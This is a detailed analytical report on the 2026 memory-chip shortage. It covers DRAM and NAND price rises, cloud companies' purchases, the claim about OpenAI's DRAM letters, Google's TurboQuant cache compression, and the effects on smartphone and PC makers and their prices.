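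DDR4 is an old type of memory, so the price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip is a better guide for new computers. Its contract price rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, TechRadar reports, and 东方财富网 puts it at about $52 in October 2026. The chips for a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory therefore went from about $70 to more than $400 in a year. 东方财富网 also says the October 2026 price was more than twice the price at the end of 2025. If so, a good part of the increase came in the last weeks of 2025, and a comparison starting in December 2025 will show a much smaller rise than one starting that October.

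Both chips cost at least $3 per gigabit in September, over 50% more than Counterpoint's average for all DRAM in the quarter. One likely reason is that the largest buyers pay less because their contracts limit prices. TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) describes these limits in several American cloud companies' multi-year agreements. PC makers buying on shorter terms have less protection.

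The NAND benchmark is a 128-gigabit MLC chip, an older design used in memory cards and USB drives. Its price stayed at $30.61 in October and fell 8% to $28.20 in November, the first fall in 23 months. 이데일리 attributes the fall to customers switching to other kinds of NAND because MLC had become expensive and hard to get. The benchmark is therefore a poor guide to enterprise SSD prices.

### Spot and shop prices

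Spot prices were falling in late November but were still well above contract prices. On November 27 the DDR4 benchmark chip cost $42.71 on the spot market, 53% more than its November contract price. The DDR5 chip cost $60.33, about 16% more than its October contract price. Both spot prices had fallen nearly 1% since the previous session.

In the spring of 2026, spot DRAM prices fell while TrendForce was forecasting a 58–63% rise in contract prices. TechSpot reports two explanations for the drop: distributors had begun to sell memory they had stockpiled early in the rally, and some cleared their stock after Google announced TurboQuant, a technique for compressing the data that AI models keep in memory. Spot sales are a small part of the market, so the drop did little to help PC makers that buy on contract.

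The contract price of the benchmark NAND chip fell in November, after spot prices had dropped by more than 20%, according to 서's *낸드플래시 가격 20% 내려, 내년 1분기부터 계약가격도 하락 전망* (2026). Sellers were cutting prices to clear stock while buyers waited for further drops, according to 서's *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'* (2026).

Shop prices add the costs and margins of module makers and retailers, and older stock can delay a rise. Burke, Williams and Thang (2026), in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*, compared average prices in samples of product listings from September 2025 and September 2026:

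| Product | Rise in shop price |
|---|---|
| 32 GB of DDR5 | 363% |
| 32 GB of DDR4 | 294% |
| 2 TB SSD, older SATA type | 183% |
| 2 TB SSD, faster NVMe type | 137% |

Retail DDR5 cost about 4.6 times as much as a year earlier, close to the 4.5 times from Counterpoint's figures. SSD prices rose far less than revenue per bit of NAND. TrendForce said in July that weak demand for consumer storage kept module makers from passing on all of their higher costs, which probably explains some of the difference.

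### Why a small shortfall moved prices so much

Makers could not quickly close the 4% DRAM shortfall that GF Securities estimated, so the price had to rise until buyers cut their purchases by that amount. The size of the increase depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. With an elasticity of 0.1, a 10% higher price reduces purchases by about 1%.

If supply is fixed and the elasticity, e, stays constant, purchases are proportional to the price raised to the power −e. To bring purchases down to 96% of their old level, the price has to be multiplied by 0.96^(−1/e):

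- With e = 0.1, the price is multiplied by about 1.5.
- With e = 0.05, it is multiplied by about 2.3.

These elasticities are illustrative, not measured. For a 4% gap alone to have tripled prices in the first half of 2026, the elasticity would have to be below 0.04, which seems very low over six months. With an elasticity of 0.1, prices would triple if the gap were about 10%. More likely, the gap was wider than 4% or grew after February.

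Demand also became more sensitive to price as the year went on. A phone maker can ignore a doubling in the price of a part only if the part is cheap. In the second quarter, the memory in some low-cost consumer products cost more than the products sold for, according to EMSNow. By July, TrendForce was describing PC and phone makers as close to the limit of what they could afford, and some PC brands later put smaller SSDs in their mainstream models. This sensitivity to price is probably one reason price rises slowed so much in the second half of the year, even though memory was still scarce.

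### Hoarding

Buyers who expect a shortage order more than they need, which makes the shortage worse. A company that adds four weeks' worth of memory to its stock over half a year has to buy about 15% more than it uses. If a quarter of all buyers did this, the extra demand would nearly equal the gap that GF Securities estimated.

There is good evidence that buyers hoarded memory throughout the year. TrendForce reported in February that buyers were stockpiling enterprise SSDs. PC makers built up their SSD stocks aggressively in the first half of the year, partly because they feared that servers would take all the available capacity. In the third quarter, phone makers held an average of 12–14 weeks' worth of DRAM, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26*. The head of research at the South Korean brokerage KB Securities estimated that by late November the memory makers themselves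 had less than ten days' worth of stock, which suggests that much of the industry's reserve had moved from sellers to buyers.

By the third quarter, some of these stockpiles were probably already reducing demand. Phone makers were in less of a hurry to agree on prices, and TrendForce put the rise in phone DRAM prices at only 8–13%. PC makers with plenty of SSDs resisted further increases, forcing suppliers to be more flexible. Chinese cloud companies cut their SSD orders, citing high stocks and difficulty getting AI accelerators. But North American cloud companies bought the DRAM that Chinese companies had given up, and PC makers were still stocking up on DRAM in October because they expected tight supply in 2027.

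## The cloud companies that bought the memory

Cloud companies were on course to spend around $400 billion on memory in 2026, or 40–50% of the world total. They secured it by ordering early at almost any price, and later signing multi-year contracts. Higher memory prices probably account for about half of the growth in their capital spending that year, and possibly more.

### Open-ended orders and long-term agreements

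In October 2025, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta told Micron they would take as much memory as it could deliver, whatever the price. Reuters reported these open-ended orders that December in *The AI frenzy is driving a new global supply chain crisis*, citing two people briefed on the talks. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent sent executives to Samsung and SK hynix in October and November to lobby for supply. By then, DRAM suppliers had two to four weeks of stock, down from 13–17 weeks in late 2024.

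Open-ended orders help explain why a small shortfall raised prices so much. If half of all demand comes from buyers who ignore the price, the other buyers have to make all the cuts, and the price has to rise much further before they cut enough to cover the shortfall.

SK hynix said in October 2025 that it had sold all its chips for 2026. By early January, purchases by American and Chinese cloud companies had left the whole industry's 2026 capacity nearly sold out, according to a Taiwanese newspaper report cited in TrendForce's *Memory Shortages Reportedly Spark CSP Buying Spree* (2026). Suppliers and buyers were expected to settle some 2027 contracts as early as the first quarter.

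Long-term agreements suit makers as well as buyers, because they give some assurance that a new fab will have customers when it opens. That matters a lot to companies that lost money in 2023. Some suppliers also ask for payment in advance, which is easier for a large cloud company than for a small electronics firm. Agreements signed from the second quarter of 2026 onward sometimes include a price ceiling.

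In October 2026, SK hynix told investors that it had effectively sold all its DRAM and HBM through 2029, as 권 reported, but that total includes volumes still under negotiation. Signed long-term agreements covered at least half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Memory without a signed agreement could still go to another buyer or sell at a different price.

### Does OpenAI consume 40% of the world's DRAM?

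A widely repeated claim is that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses 40% of all DRAM. It goes back to October 1, 2025, when OpenAI announced partnerships with Samsung and SK hynix for Stargate, its data center program. OpenAI (2025) said the two companies planned to scale up production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". The announcement doesn't include a purchase, a price or a delivery date.

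Tom's Hardware calculated that the 900,000 wafers would be around 40% of world DRAM capacity, which TechInsights estimated at about 2.07 million wafers a month. The exact figure is 43%, but it compares possible future demand with roughly current capacity. According to Reuters, Stargate would need that many wafers by 2029. If DRAM capacity grew by 8% a year until then, 900,000 wafers would be about 32% of it.

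The companies had signed letters of intent, which precede a formal contract and do not oblige anyone to buy. Kotaku points out that OpenAI had not bought the DRAM. Such letters are common in this industry. Peers reports in *Why Investors Shouldn’t Panic About Nvidia’s Commitments* that Nvidia's $500 billion partnership with SK Group, SK hynix's parent, was also based on letters of intent when the two announced it.

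The 40% figure is also hard to reconcile with the 2026 market. TrendForce estimated that HBM and ordinary server modules together would take 51% of DRAM bits that year. Because HBM uses more silicon per bit, that is nearly 60% of the wafers. If OpenAI were getting 40% of all wafers, less than a third of this server memory would be left for Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and everyone else.

How much memory OpenAI has received since 2025 is mostly unknown, and no figure for wafers delivered under the letters seems to be public. The clearest sign of supply is that Samsung is reportedly providing HBM4 for Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip of its own, according to TrendForce's *OpenAI Says It Is Working with Samsung on Next-Gen Chips* (2026). OpenAI also rents servers from other companies, and so uses a lot of memory that those companies bought.

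Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was still looking for memory a year after the letters. He returned to Seoul at the end of October 2026 needing both chips and billions of dollars in funding, Jie (2026) reported in *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies*. He met about 50 Samsung executives and had lunch with SK's chairman, but neither company announced a new memory deal, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*. Samsung had already sold all its HBM for 2027.

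The letters could still have worsened the shortage even if they led to no deliveries. The four American companies placed their open-ended orders with Micron in the same month as OpenAI's announcement, and a buyer who believed a rival had reserved 40% of the world's DRAM would have had good reason to hurry. But supplies were already tight, so it's hard to say how much difference the announcement made.

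### How much of the spending goes on memory

In October 2026, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* put planned 2026 capital spending at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. In early August, TrendForce's *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) estimated that these four companies, together with Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, would spend at least $886.7 billion in 2026, about 90% more than in 2025, and about $1.3 trillion in 2027. The five American companies account for nearly 90% of the 2026 total.

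Later that month, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimated that memory would take 47% of cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The release refers only to major cloud companies, presumably the same nine. Combining the two estimates gives these amounts:

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total capital spending | $887 billion | about $1,300 billion |
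| Memory | $417 billion | $884 billion |
| Everything else | $470 billion | $416 billion |

The 2026 figure is plausible, though perhaps high. Gartner (2026), another research firm, forecast world memory revenue of $837 billion for the year, so the nine companies would be buying half of it by value. TrendForce's own forecasts imply a market of about $1 trillion, which would make their share just over 40%. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis has a much lower estimate, with memory at about 30% of large cloud companies' spending in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That would be $266 billion.

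The 68% estimate for 2027 is more doubtful. Under Gartner's forecast for that year, the nine companies would have to buy 82% of the world's memory by value, leaving very little for phones, PCs and cars. The estimate is more plausible under TrendForce's larger forecast for the memory market, but TrendForce lowered that forecast in November. The 68% estimate would also mean that spending on processors, buildings and power equipment falls by more than a tenth during a construction boom.

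### Price and quantity

Most of the increase in memory spending comes from price. TrendForce expected contract prices for server DRAM to rise by about 270% over 2026, after 64% in the second half of 2025. For enterprise SSDs it expected 235%, after about 35%. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) gives the quarterly figures behind the DRAM estimate:

| Quarter of 2026 | Server DDR5 | LPDDR5X | HBM4 |
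|---|---|---|---|
| First | +93–98% | +58–85% | not given |
| Second | +53–58% | +80–85% | 0% |
| Third (estimate) | +13–18% | +8–13% | 0% |
| Fourth (forecast) | +3–8% | 0–5% | 0% |

The memory and SSDs around the accelerators drove up the bill in 2026. Prices for HBM4, the memory in the accelerators themselves, stayed flat.

By a rough calculation, higher memory prices would account for about $290 billion of the $420 billion by which the nine companies' capital spending grew in 2026. In Gartner's figures, world memory revenue rises 3.8-fold that year. If makers shipped about 17% more bits, the average price was about 3.25 times that of 2025. At 2025 prices, the companies' $417 billion of memory would have cost about $128 billion. If memory was instead 30% of their capital spending, SemiAnalysis' figure, higher prices would account for about $185 billion, or 44% of the growth. Either way,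 the amount of equipment the companies were getting grew by much less than the 90% that their spending did.

TrendForce expects the supply of server DRAM and HBM to grow by 27% in 2027, while memory spending in the first table grows by 112%. If the companies' purchases grow in line with supply, the average price they pay must rise by about two-thirds. Part of that rise is already certain, because prices at the end of 2026 are well above the year's average. TrendForce also expects HBM contract prices to catch up, rising by 70–140%.

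### Costlier and scarcer computing

Higher HBM prices will affect AI more directly than the increases of 2026 did. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that memory's share of component spending on AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. At that share, a 70–140% increase in HBM prices would raise component costs by 44–88%. Nvidia charges far more for an accelerator than its parts cost, so it could absorb some of the increase, but TrendForce thinks expensive memory gives Nvidia more justification for raising prices.

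Cloud companies would then have to spend more to get the number of accelerators they had planned for. Some have little room to do so. TrendForce notes that a few had negative free cash flow in 2026, meaning they spent more than their business brought in. It considers the effect of memory prices on their investment plans a key uncertainty for 2027. Smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI may struggle sooner. Kim Yong-kwan, who heads strategy at Samsung's chip division, played this down in November, saying these smaller companies make up only about 8% of the market.

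Memory supply also limits how quickly the companies can add computing capacity, whatever they are willing to pay. One memory executive told Reuters in late 2025 that the shortage would delay future data center projects. But in August 2026, TrendForce raised its forecast for that year's growth in AI server shipments from 28% to nearly 31%. AI servers got priority for memory, and the shortage fell mostly on other products. The limit could be tighter in 2027. If the supply of server memory grows by 27% and each server needs as much memory as before, the number of servers can't grow much faster than that unless the companies draw on their stockpiles.

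Cloud companies could get around the shortage by using less memory per server. TrendForce lists several options, including smaller server modules, less HBM on future accelerators, and chips with a particular AI model built permanently into the silicon. Such a chip saves memory because it doesn't have to fetch the model's weights from DRAM, but the owner needs a new chip to change the model.

### TurboQuant

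Software can also reduce the need for memory. On March 24, 2026, Google publicized TurboQuant, a method for compressing the key-value cache, which is the record of a conversation that a model keeps in the accelerator's memory. The cache stores vectors (long lists of numbers) for every token so far. It grows with the length of the conversation and the number of users, and can take up a large part of the HBM.

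Models usually store each number in the cache in 16 bits. TurboQuant reduces this to around three by rounding the numbers very coarsely, which would normally do a lot of damage. A few numbers in each vector tend to be much larger than the rest, and rounding steps wide enough for the large ones wipe out the small ones. TurboQuant deals with this in two steps:

- It rotates each vector in a random direction. This spreads the large values over the whole vector while preserving lengths and angles, so one fixed set of rounding steps works well for every number.
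- It reserves one bit per number for the rounding error that is left. This corrects a bias in the comparisons between vectors that the model uses to decide which earlier tokens matter.

Google reported that the cache took up a sixth of the memory in its tests and that one step of the calculation ran up to eight times faster on Nvidia's H100 accelerator.

Shares in Micron, Sandisk, Western Digital and Seagate fell on the news. Memory companies' share prices depended on the expectation that AI's demand for memory would keep growing for years, and a sixfold saving seemed to threaten that. Some of the selling was hard to justify, since Western Digital and Seagate make hard disks, which do not hold a running model's cache. The method had also been public since April 2025, when the researchers posted their paper.

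The sixfold saving applies only to the cache, and the model takes up as much memory as before. Suppose an accelerator's 186 gigabytes are split evenly between the two. TurboQuant would shrink the cache from 93 gigabytes to 15.5, so the total would fall by 42%. Many operators already store the cache in 8 bits or fewer, so they would save less. Operators can also use the freed memory to serve more users or handle longer conversations. They would then still need as many accelerators, and might want more because each one earns more.

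The announcement had no visible effect on what large buyers paid, since contract prices kept rising that spring while spot prices dipped.

### The Chinese order cuts

Demand from Chinese cloud companies weakened late in the year. In August, TrendForce had expected capital spending by ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to grow by more than 80% in 2026. At the start of the fourth quarter, some Chinese cloud companies began cutting the amount of server DRAM they wanted for 2027, according to a TrendForce release that TechPowerUp republished as *Cuts to Chinese CSP Demand Expecting to Slow Memory Industry Revenue Growth*. Around the middle of the quarter, they began cutting their demand for enterprise SSDs too. The DRAM cuts affected only demand outside long-term agreements, which suggests that the companies were honoring those agreements.

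The main reported reason is a shortage of accelerators, and China restricts purchases of them from abroad. Without them, a data center has less use for the memory and SSDs that go with them. Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027 as Chinese cloud firms* (2026) also cites high inventories and fierce competition over the price of tokens, which AI companies charge for by the million. 권 also mentions delays in making money from AI. Inventories are high partly because these companies had been lobbying for every chip they could get a year before.

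North American cloud companies quickly took the DRAM. They had raised their forecasts for 2027, with projects for AI agents and general-purpose servers already under construction, and DRAM was still scarce enough that they wanted any that became available. They also ordered more SSDs, but not enough to offset the Chinese cuts. NAND makers were adding supply, and TrendForce expected 25–30% more bits in 2027, so there was less reason to buy SSDs early. By November, TrendForce was forecasting a NAND surplus and a continued DRAM shortage for 2027.

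## Smartphones: Apple, Qualcomm, SMIC and the cheap handset

Phone makers are on course to ship about 14% fewer smartphones in 2026 than in 2025, the largest annual fall on record. Almost all of the decline is in Android phones, especially cheap ones. Apple and Samsung are shipping about as many phones as the year before. The average phone costs nearly 29% more, so total spending on phones will rise.

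### Apple's margins

On Apple's January 29 earnings call, Tim Cook said memory had a "minimal impact" on the company's December-quarter gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of products and services. He expected a slightly larger effect in the next quarter, which Apple had already included in its gross margin forecast of 48–49%, according to AppleInsider. Fortune (2026) reported that one analyst on the call was "shocked" at how high that forecast was, given what was happening to memory prices.

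Cook warned of lower margins for Apple as a whole, though Mochizuki wrote that the warning was about iPhones. Apple's overall margin includes services such as the App Store, which don't need a memory chip for each sale, so the iPhone margin could fall further than the overall margin.

Apple (2026) reported a gross margin of 50.1% for the quarter that ended on June 27. Tariff refunds added about two points, so the margin would otherwise have been about 48%, at the bottom of the range Apple had forecast for the previous quarter. The contract price of conventional DRAM had roughly tripled by then. The increase probably had little effect on Apple at first because it buys memory ahead. In December 2025, IDC wrote that Apple's cash and long-term agreements let it secure memory 12–24 months in advance.

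Cook was much gloomier on July 30, on his last earnings call as chief executive, when he compared memory pricing to a "100-year flood" (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tim Cook signed off on his final Apple earnings call*). Apple had raised Mac and iPad prices in June (Ortutay, 2026, *Tim Cook’s last quarter as Apple CEO*). Cook said it had done so "reluctantly" and that memory would increasingly affect the business after September (Earnings Call Intelligence, 2026, *AAPL Q3'26 Conference Call Notes*).

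### Why phone makers bought fewer processors

Cristiano Amon expected Qualcomm to sell fewer processors, even though they were not in short supply. He said that "memory availability will determine the overall size of the handset market" (China Daily, 2026).

If a phone maker plans to build 10 million phones but can get memory for only 8.5 million, it has no use for the other 1.5 million processors, screens and cameras. Qualcomm cannot win those orders back by cutting its price, because a cheaper processor does not get the phone maker any more memory. Processor orders can also fall faster than phone production at first, because a company that expects to build fewer phones needs a smaller stock of processors and uses up some of what it has before buying more. On Qualcomm's February earnings call, Amon said several phone makers, particularly in China, were already reducing production plans and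 inventory.

SMIC, the Chinese contract chipmaker, had the same problem. In November 2025 its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said customers were holding back orders for early 2026 because nobody knew how much memory would be available for phones and cars. In October 2026, IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported that some phone makers had instead raised their production plans, despite weak sales, because they expected parts to be scarcer in 2027.

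Later figures support Amon's argument. Counterpoint expects shipments of phone processors to fall by 14% in 2026, and by more than 30% for entry-level ones, according to Wang's *Memory costs overtake smartphone chip costs* (2026). In August it forecast a 14.3% fall for phones themselves, according to ケータイ Watch's *2026年はグローバル出荷台数14.3％減、28年から市場回復の見通し カウンターポイントの市場予測で* (2026). 凤凰网's *Counterpoint：預计2027年全球智能手机出货再降6%* (2026) reports that several large phone assemblers cut capacity after the big Android brands reduced their orders.

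### The cost of a cheap and an expensive phone

In February, Counterpoint said DRAM could soon make up 30% of the bill of materials (the total cost of the parts) of a low-end phone, up from 10% in early 2025. If the other parts still cost the same, the DRAM would cost nearly four times as much. In a phone with $90 of other parts, it would go from $10 to about $39.

That figure excludes NAND. By March, Counterpoint Research's *Memory Price Surge Triggers Shifts in Smartphone BOM Structure* (2026) put the combined cost of DRAM and NAND at 43% of the parts cost of a phone with a wholesale price below $200.

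The table shows how higher memory prices affect two hypothetical phones. Memory starts at 20% of the cheap phone's parts cost, Counterpoint Research's estimate for the third quarter of 2025, and 13% of the expensive phone's. The 13% is derived from Counterpoint's *Accessible Flagship Smartphones Might be the Best Value for Consumers in 2026* (2026), which puts memory at up to 40% of the parts cost of an $800 phone, three times the share a year earlier. The other numbers are illustrative.

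| | Cheap phone | Expensive phone |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale price | $120 | $800 |
| Memory | $20 | $52 |
| Other parts | $80 | $348 |
| Left after paying for parts | $20 | $400 |
| Left if memory costs twice as much | $0 | $348 |
| Left if memory costs four times as much | −$40 | $244 |

The maker also has to pay for assembly, development and advertising out of what is left. When memory doubles in price, the cheap phone's maker has nothing left for these, while the expensive phone loses 13% of its margin. When memory quadruples in price, the expensive phone's costs rise by more in dollars ($156, compared with $60), but its maker can recover the money by raising the phone's price about 20%. The cheap phone would have to cost 50% more, which would put it in competition with phones from better-known brands.

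Costs rose at least as much as in this example. Counterpoint Research's *Reshuffling the BoM* (2026) estimated that the parts for a low-end phone cost 70% more in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, almost entirely because of memory. If memory had been 20% of the cost, that rise would bring it to 53%. *Global Smartphone Market to Crash 12.6% in 2027* (Baburajan K, 2026) gives Counterpoint's latest figure for memory's share as 54%. IDC's figure is over 65%, perhaps because it refers to even cheaper phones.

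The shortage also affected premium phones. Counterpoint estimated that their parts cost nearly 50% more than a year earlier and that DRAM cost more than the processor. It put the increase in parts costs for an iPhone 18 Pro Max with one terabyte of storage at nearly $300. It expected margins on new flagship phones to be slightly lower than on the 2025 models, even after price increases.

### IDC's forecasts for 2026

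IDC counts new phones when makers ship them, so its totals include unsold phones in warehouses. Its analysts talk to phone makers, suppliers and distributors, and it updates its forecasts every quarter. The forecasting method is proprietary, so outsiders can judge it mainly by how accurate past forecasts were.

The November 2025 forecast in the table comes from Developing Telecoms' *IDC*, and the February forecast comes from Popal and Jeronimo's *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026* (2026). The May figures are from IDC's *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13.9% in 2026* (2026), and the August figures are from IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026). Baburajan K reports the December figures.

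| Date of forecast | Shipments in 2026 | Average price in 2026 | Shipments in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | −0.9% | not given | not given |
| February 2026 | −12.9% | $523 | +2% |
| May 2026 | −13.9% | $550 | −1.1% |
| August 2026 | −16.7% | $581 | about −3% |
| December 2026 | −14.0% | $586 | −12.6% |

The August figure for 2027 is calculated from the 72 million phones that IDC later removed from that forecast.

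In November 2025, IDC expected a small fall in smartphone shipments in 2026, partly because Apple had decided to delay its next basic iPhone until early 2027, according to iTiger's *RPT-IDC sees global smartphone shipments dipping in 2026 as memory costs bite*. In December, IDC kept its official forecast but added two worse scenarios, in which shipments would fall by 2.9% or 5.2%. Ten weeks later it forecast a 12.9% fall, and IDC's *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (2026) acknowledged that the outlook was now worse than its most pessimistic scenario.

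Memory was still the main cause in May, but IDC also mentioned the US-Iran war, which had raised oil prices and transport costs. Some of the later downgrades therefore had little to do with AI data centers.

The August forecast was too pessimistic about 2026. IDC had expected shipments to fall 27.2% in the second half of the year. In the third quarter they fell 22%, to 255.3 million, which was still the worst quarterly fall it had ever recorded. But the improvement may be temporary. In December, IDC added about 35 million phones to its 2026 forecast and cut twice as many from its 2027 forecast. If makers are building phones early, before supply tightens, some of the phones they ship in 2026 will sit in stock and replace shipments in 2027.

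Other forecasters went through a similar series of downgrades:

- Counterpoint forecast a 2.1% fall in December 2025, according to MacTech (2025). It was at 12% by March and 13.9% by late November, as Prokerala's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026) reported.
- Omdia, another research firm, had expected 7% and changed this to 12.2%, according to Telecompaper's *Smartphone prices to hit record high as volumes fall 12% in 2026*.
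- Some phone makers still thought in July that the fall might be in single digits, according to Wang (2026), in *Memory price surge may soften 2026 smartphone shipment declines*.

IDC and Counterpoint now have almost identical forecasts for 2026. Their agreement doesn't make the forecasts reliable, because they also roughly agreed at the end of 2025, when both were far too optimistic. For 2027, Counterpoint expects a further fall of 6% and IDC expects one of 12.6%, a difference of about 70 million phones.

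### Record prices and regional falls

In February, IDC forecast that the average smartphone price would reach a record $523 in 2026. By December it had raised the forecast to $586, 28.7% more than in 2025. It expected the average to be $736 in the fourth quarter and $682 in 2027. Its December figures imply that total spending on phones will grow by about 11% in 2026, despite the fall in shipments.

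The average price rises because makers charge more for each model and sell fewer cheap models. 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026) mentions both reasons. The second effect can be large. IDC's figures imply that makers shipped about 1.27 billion phones in 2025 at an average of $455, and 173 million of these cost less than $100. If those cheap phones had cost $80 on average and had all disappeared, the average price of the rest would have been about $514, which is 13% higher, without any phone becoming more expensive. The 28.7% increase in the average price in 2026 therefore overstates how much more buyers are paying for a comparable phone.

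Regions that buy many cheap phones have the largest falls. In May, IDC forecast these changes in shipments for 2026:

| Region | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Middle East and Africa | −23% |
| Central and Eastern Europe | −19% |
| Asia Pacific without Japan and China | −14% |
| China | −13% |
| North America | −6.3% |

Nearly 60% of the phones shipped in Africa in 2025 cost less than $150, compared with about 30% in India. In North America, 60% of the phones shipped in the first quarter of 2026 cost more than $800. Chinese consumers bought 22% fewer phones during the Singles' Day sales in the fourth quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. China's market may get worse in 2027, when IDC expects it to fall 16.2%.

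### Are phones under $100 gone for good?

Popal and Jeronimo wrote in February that the shortage would make phones under $100 "permanently uneconomical", because they expected memory prices to stabilize but not return to their old level. Shipments of these phones fell almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026, according to IDC. Counterpoint expects a 36% fall for the full year, but it sorts phones by wholesale price, so the two firms may be counting different phones.

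Memory prices explain why makers are giving up on basic phones. At Counterpoint's average DRAM price for the third quarter, $1.90 per gigabit, the four gigabytes in a basic phone would cost about $61, up from around $14 a year earlier. A phone maker may pay more or less than this average, which includes server memory, but $61 leaves very little of a $100 retail price for the screen, battery, processor and storage.

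The word "permanently" is harder to defend, because it depends on memory staying expensive, and past memory booms have ended in gluts. If DRAM returned to its 2025 price, nothing technical would prevent manufacturers from making a $100 phone again. But IDC has delayed its forecast for any relief from mid-2027 to the second half of 2028, and some makers of these phones may not survive until then.

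The decline is also spreading to phones that cost a little more. IDC expects makers to ship about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Its August forecast was 285 million. People who can't afford a more expensive phone can keep their old one or buy a used one, and IDC's shipment figures include neither. IDC also thinks some people in poorer countries could go back to feature phones, which are simple phones used mainly for calls and texts.

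### Apple, Samsung and the Chinese makers

The second quarter already showed a clear split between the two leaders and the Chinese brands behind them. These are IDC's figures:

| Maker | Share, second quarter of 2025 | Share, second quarter of 2026 | Change in shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 19.4% | 22.7% | +8.1% |
| Apple | 16.3% | 20.2% | +14.9% |
| Xiaomi | 14.2% | 11.3% | −26.4% |
| Oppo | 11.7% | 10.5% | −17.1% |
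| Vivo | 8.8% | 7.7% | −19.6% |

The ranking stayed similar in the third quarter, with Samsung and Apple gaining more share.

IDC became more optimistic about Apple during the year. It first forecast that iPhone shipments would fall 8.1% in 2026, then reduced the expected fall to 5.2% in May and 1.3% in August. Its December figures imply about 254 million iPhones, roughly as many as in 2025, which would give Apple a record share of around 23%. In the second quarter, some customers bought early because they feared price increases. Apple released its first folding iPhone in the second half of the year, and IDC expects it to sell for over $2,550 on average. TrendForce warned at the end of November that higher prices could hurt later sales of the new iPhones, according to Baburajan K.

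Samsung raised the price of its Galaxy S26 by 10%, though the phone came with more storage in the base model and a larger battery. Counterpoint expects Samsung's shipments to fall by only 1% in 2026, and credits the company's ability to make its own components and its long relationships with carriers and shops. But Samsung's flagships sold less well than it had hoped, and by late November it was cutting phone production because too many were unsold.

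Xiaomi launched the Xiaomi 17 at the same price as the Xiaomi 15 but later raised prices on several phones, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). Its shipments fell the most among the top five phone makers, partly because it chose to cut back on cheap phones to protect its profits. It was reducing production again in the fourth quarter. Oppo reportedly cut its 2026 shipment forecast by as much as 20% early in the year, and its shipments fell by a similar amount, 17.1%, in the second quarter.

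Transsion is a Chinese company that sells mostly cheap phones in Africa and South Asia. Its shipments fell 15.8% in the first quarter of 2026, while the whole market fell 5.5%, according to TechInsights' *Preliminary Q1 2026 Smartphone Shipments* (2026). TechInsights attributes Transsion's decline to the company's reliance on phones under $200 and its purchases of DRAM on the open market.

Makers also changed how much memory they put in each phone. IDC predicted in February that a phone with 12 gigabytes of DRAM and 256 gigabytes of storage might be replaced by one with 8 and 128 at the same price. MacTech (2026) reported that Counterpoint had found some entry-level models going back to less DRAM, while 12 gigabytes was becoming standard in high-end phones. By November, Counterpoint said makers were also dropping their low-memory versions because these were the cheapest and least profitable.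 The average memory per phone can therefore rise even while buyers get less memory for their money.

Huawei is the main exception among the Chinese makers. Its shipments grew 19.9% in the second quarter after it kept prices steady in China while its Android rivals raised theirs. Counterpoint expects Huawei's shipments to grow 12% for the full year, partly because the company can get Chinese-made components. It expects them to fall in 2027 because of high prices and limited supply.

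## Computers, drives and network equipment

ASUS had raised its PC prices by about 30% by June 2026, and its larger rivals HP, Dell and Lenovo also raised theirs. Many customers bought early to avoid the increases, and shipments fell sharply after the middle of the year. PC makers are on course to ship about 14% fewer machines in 2026 than in 2025. Hard drives also sold out, although they store data on magnetic discs rather than chips. Cisco reported record revenue but gave a weak profit forecast.

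### Price increases at ASUS

Tom's Guide's *Asus confirms price hikes just days ahead of CES 2026* quotes a letter in which Jose Liao, who runs ASUS's systems business, announced higher prices for "certain product combinations" from January 5. The letter didn't name any products. ASUS told resellers in Taiwan that mainstream laptops would cost NT$3,000–5,000 ($94–156) more and gaming laptops NT$8,000–10,000 ($250–313) more, according to local reports cited in TrendForce's *ASUS’s Reported 15-20% Price Hike Triggers Domino Effect* (2026). The reports put the increases at 15–20%, but even the smallest, NT$3,000, was 21% of the price of an entry-level model.

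The table shows three ASUS statements, each about prices over the following few months. The March statement comes from Taipei Times (2026), the April one from Outlook Business' *ASUS Expects Laptop Prices Rising by as Much as 45% in 2026* (2026) and the June one from Digital Citizen's *ASUS Expects Smaller PC Price Increases in Late 2026*.

| Month | Increase |
|---|---|
| January | 15–20% on laptops in Taiwan |
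| March | at least 25–30% in the second quarter in Taiwan |
| April | up to 45% in India by the third quarter, compared with December 2025 |
| June | about 30% so far on parts of the range, and 0–9% more in the third quarter |

On the June figures, prices would have ended the third quarter 30–42% higher than in late 2025, slightly below the April forecast.

Liao said in March that 32 gigabytes of memory, which cost about NT$3,000 ($94) in 2025, could cost almost NT$20,000 ($625) in the second quarter. The extra $531 would by itself add 35% to the price of a $1,500 computer. Liao also blamed a shortage of Intel and AMD processors for higher computer prices.

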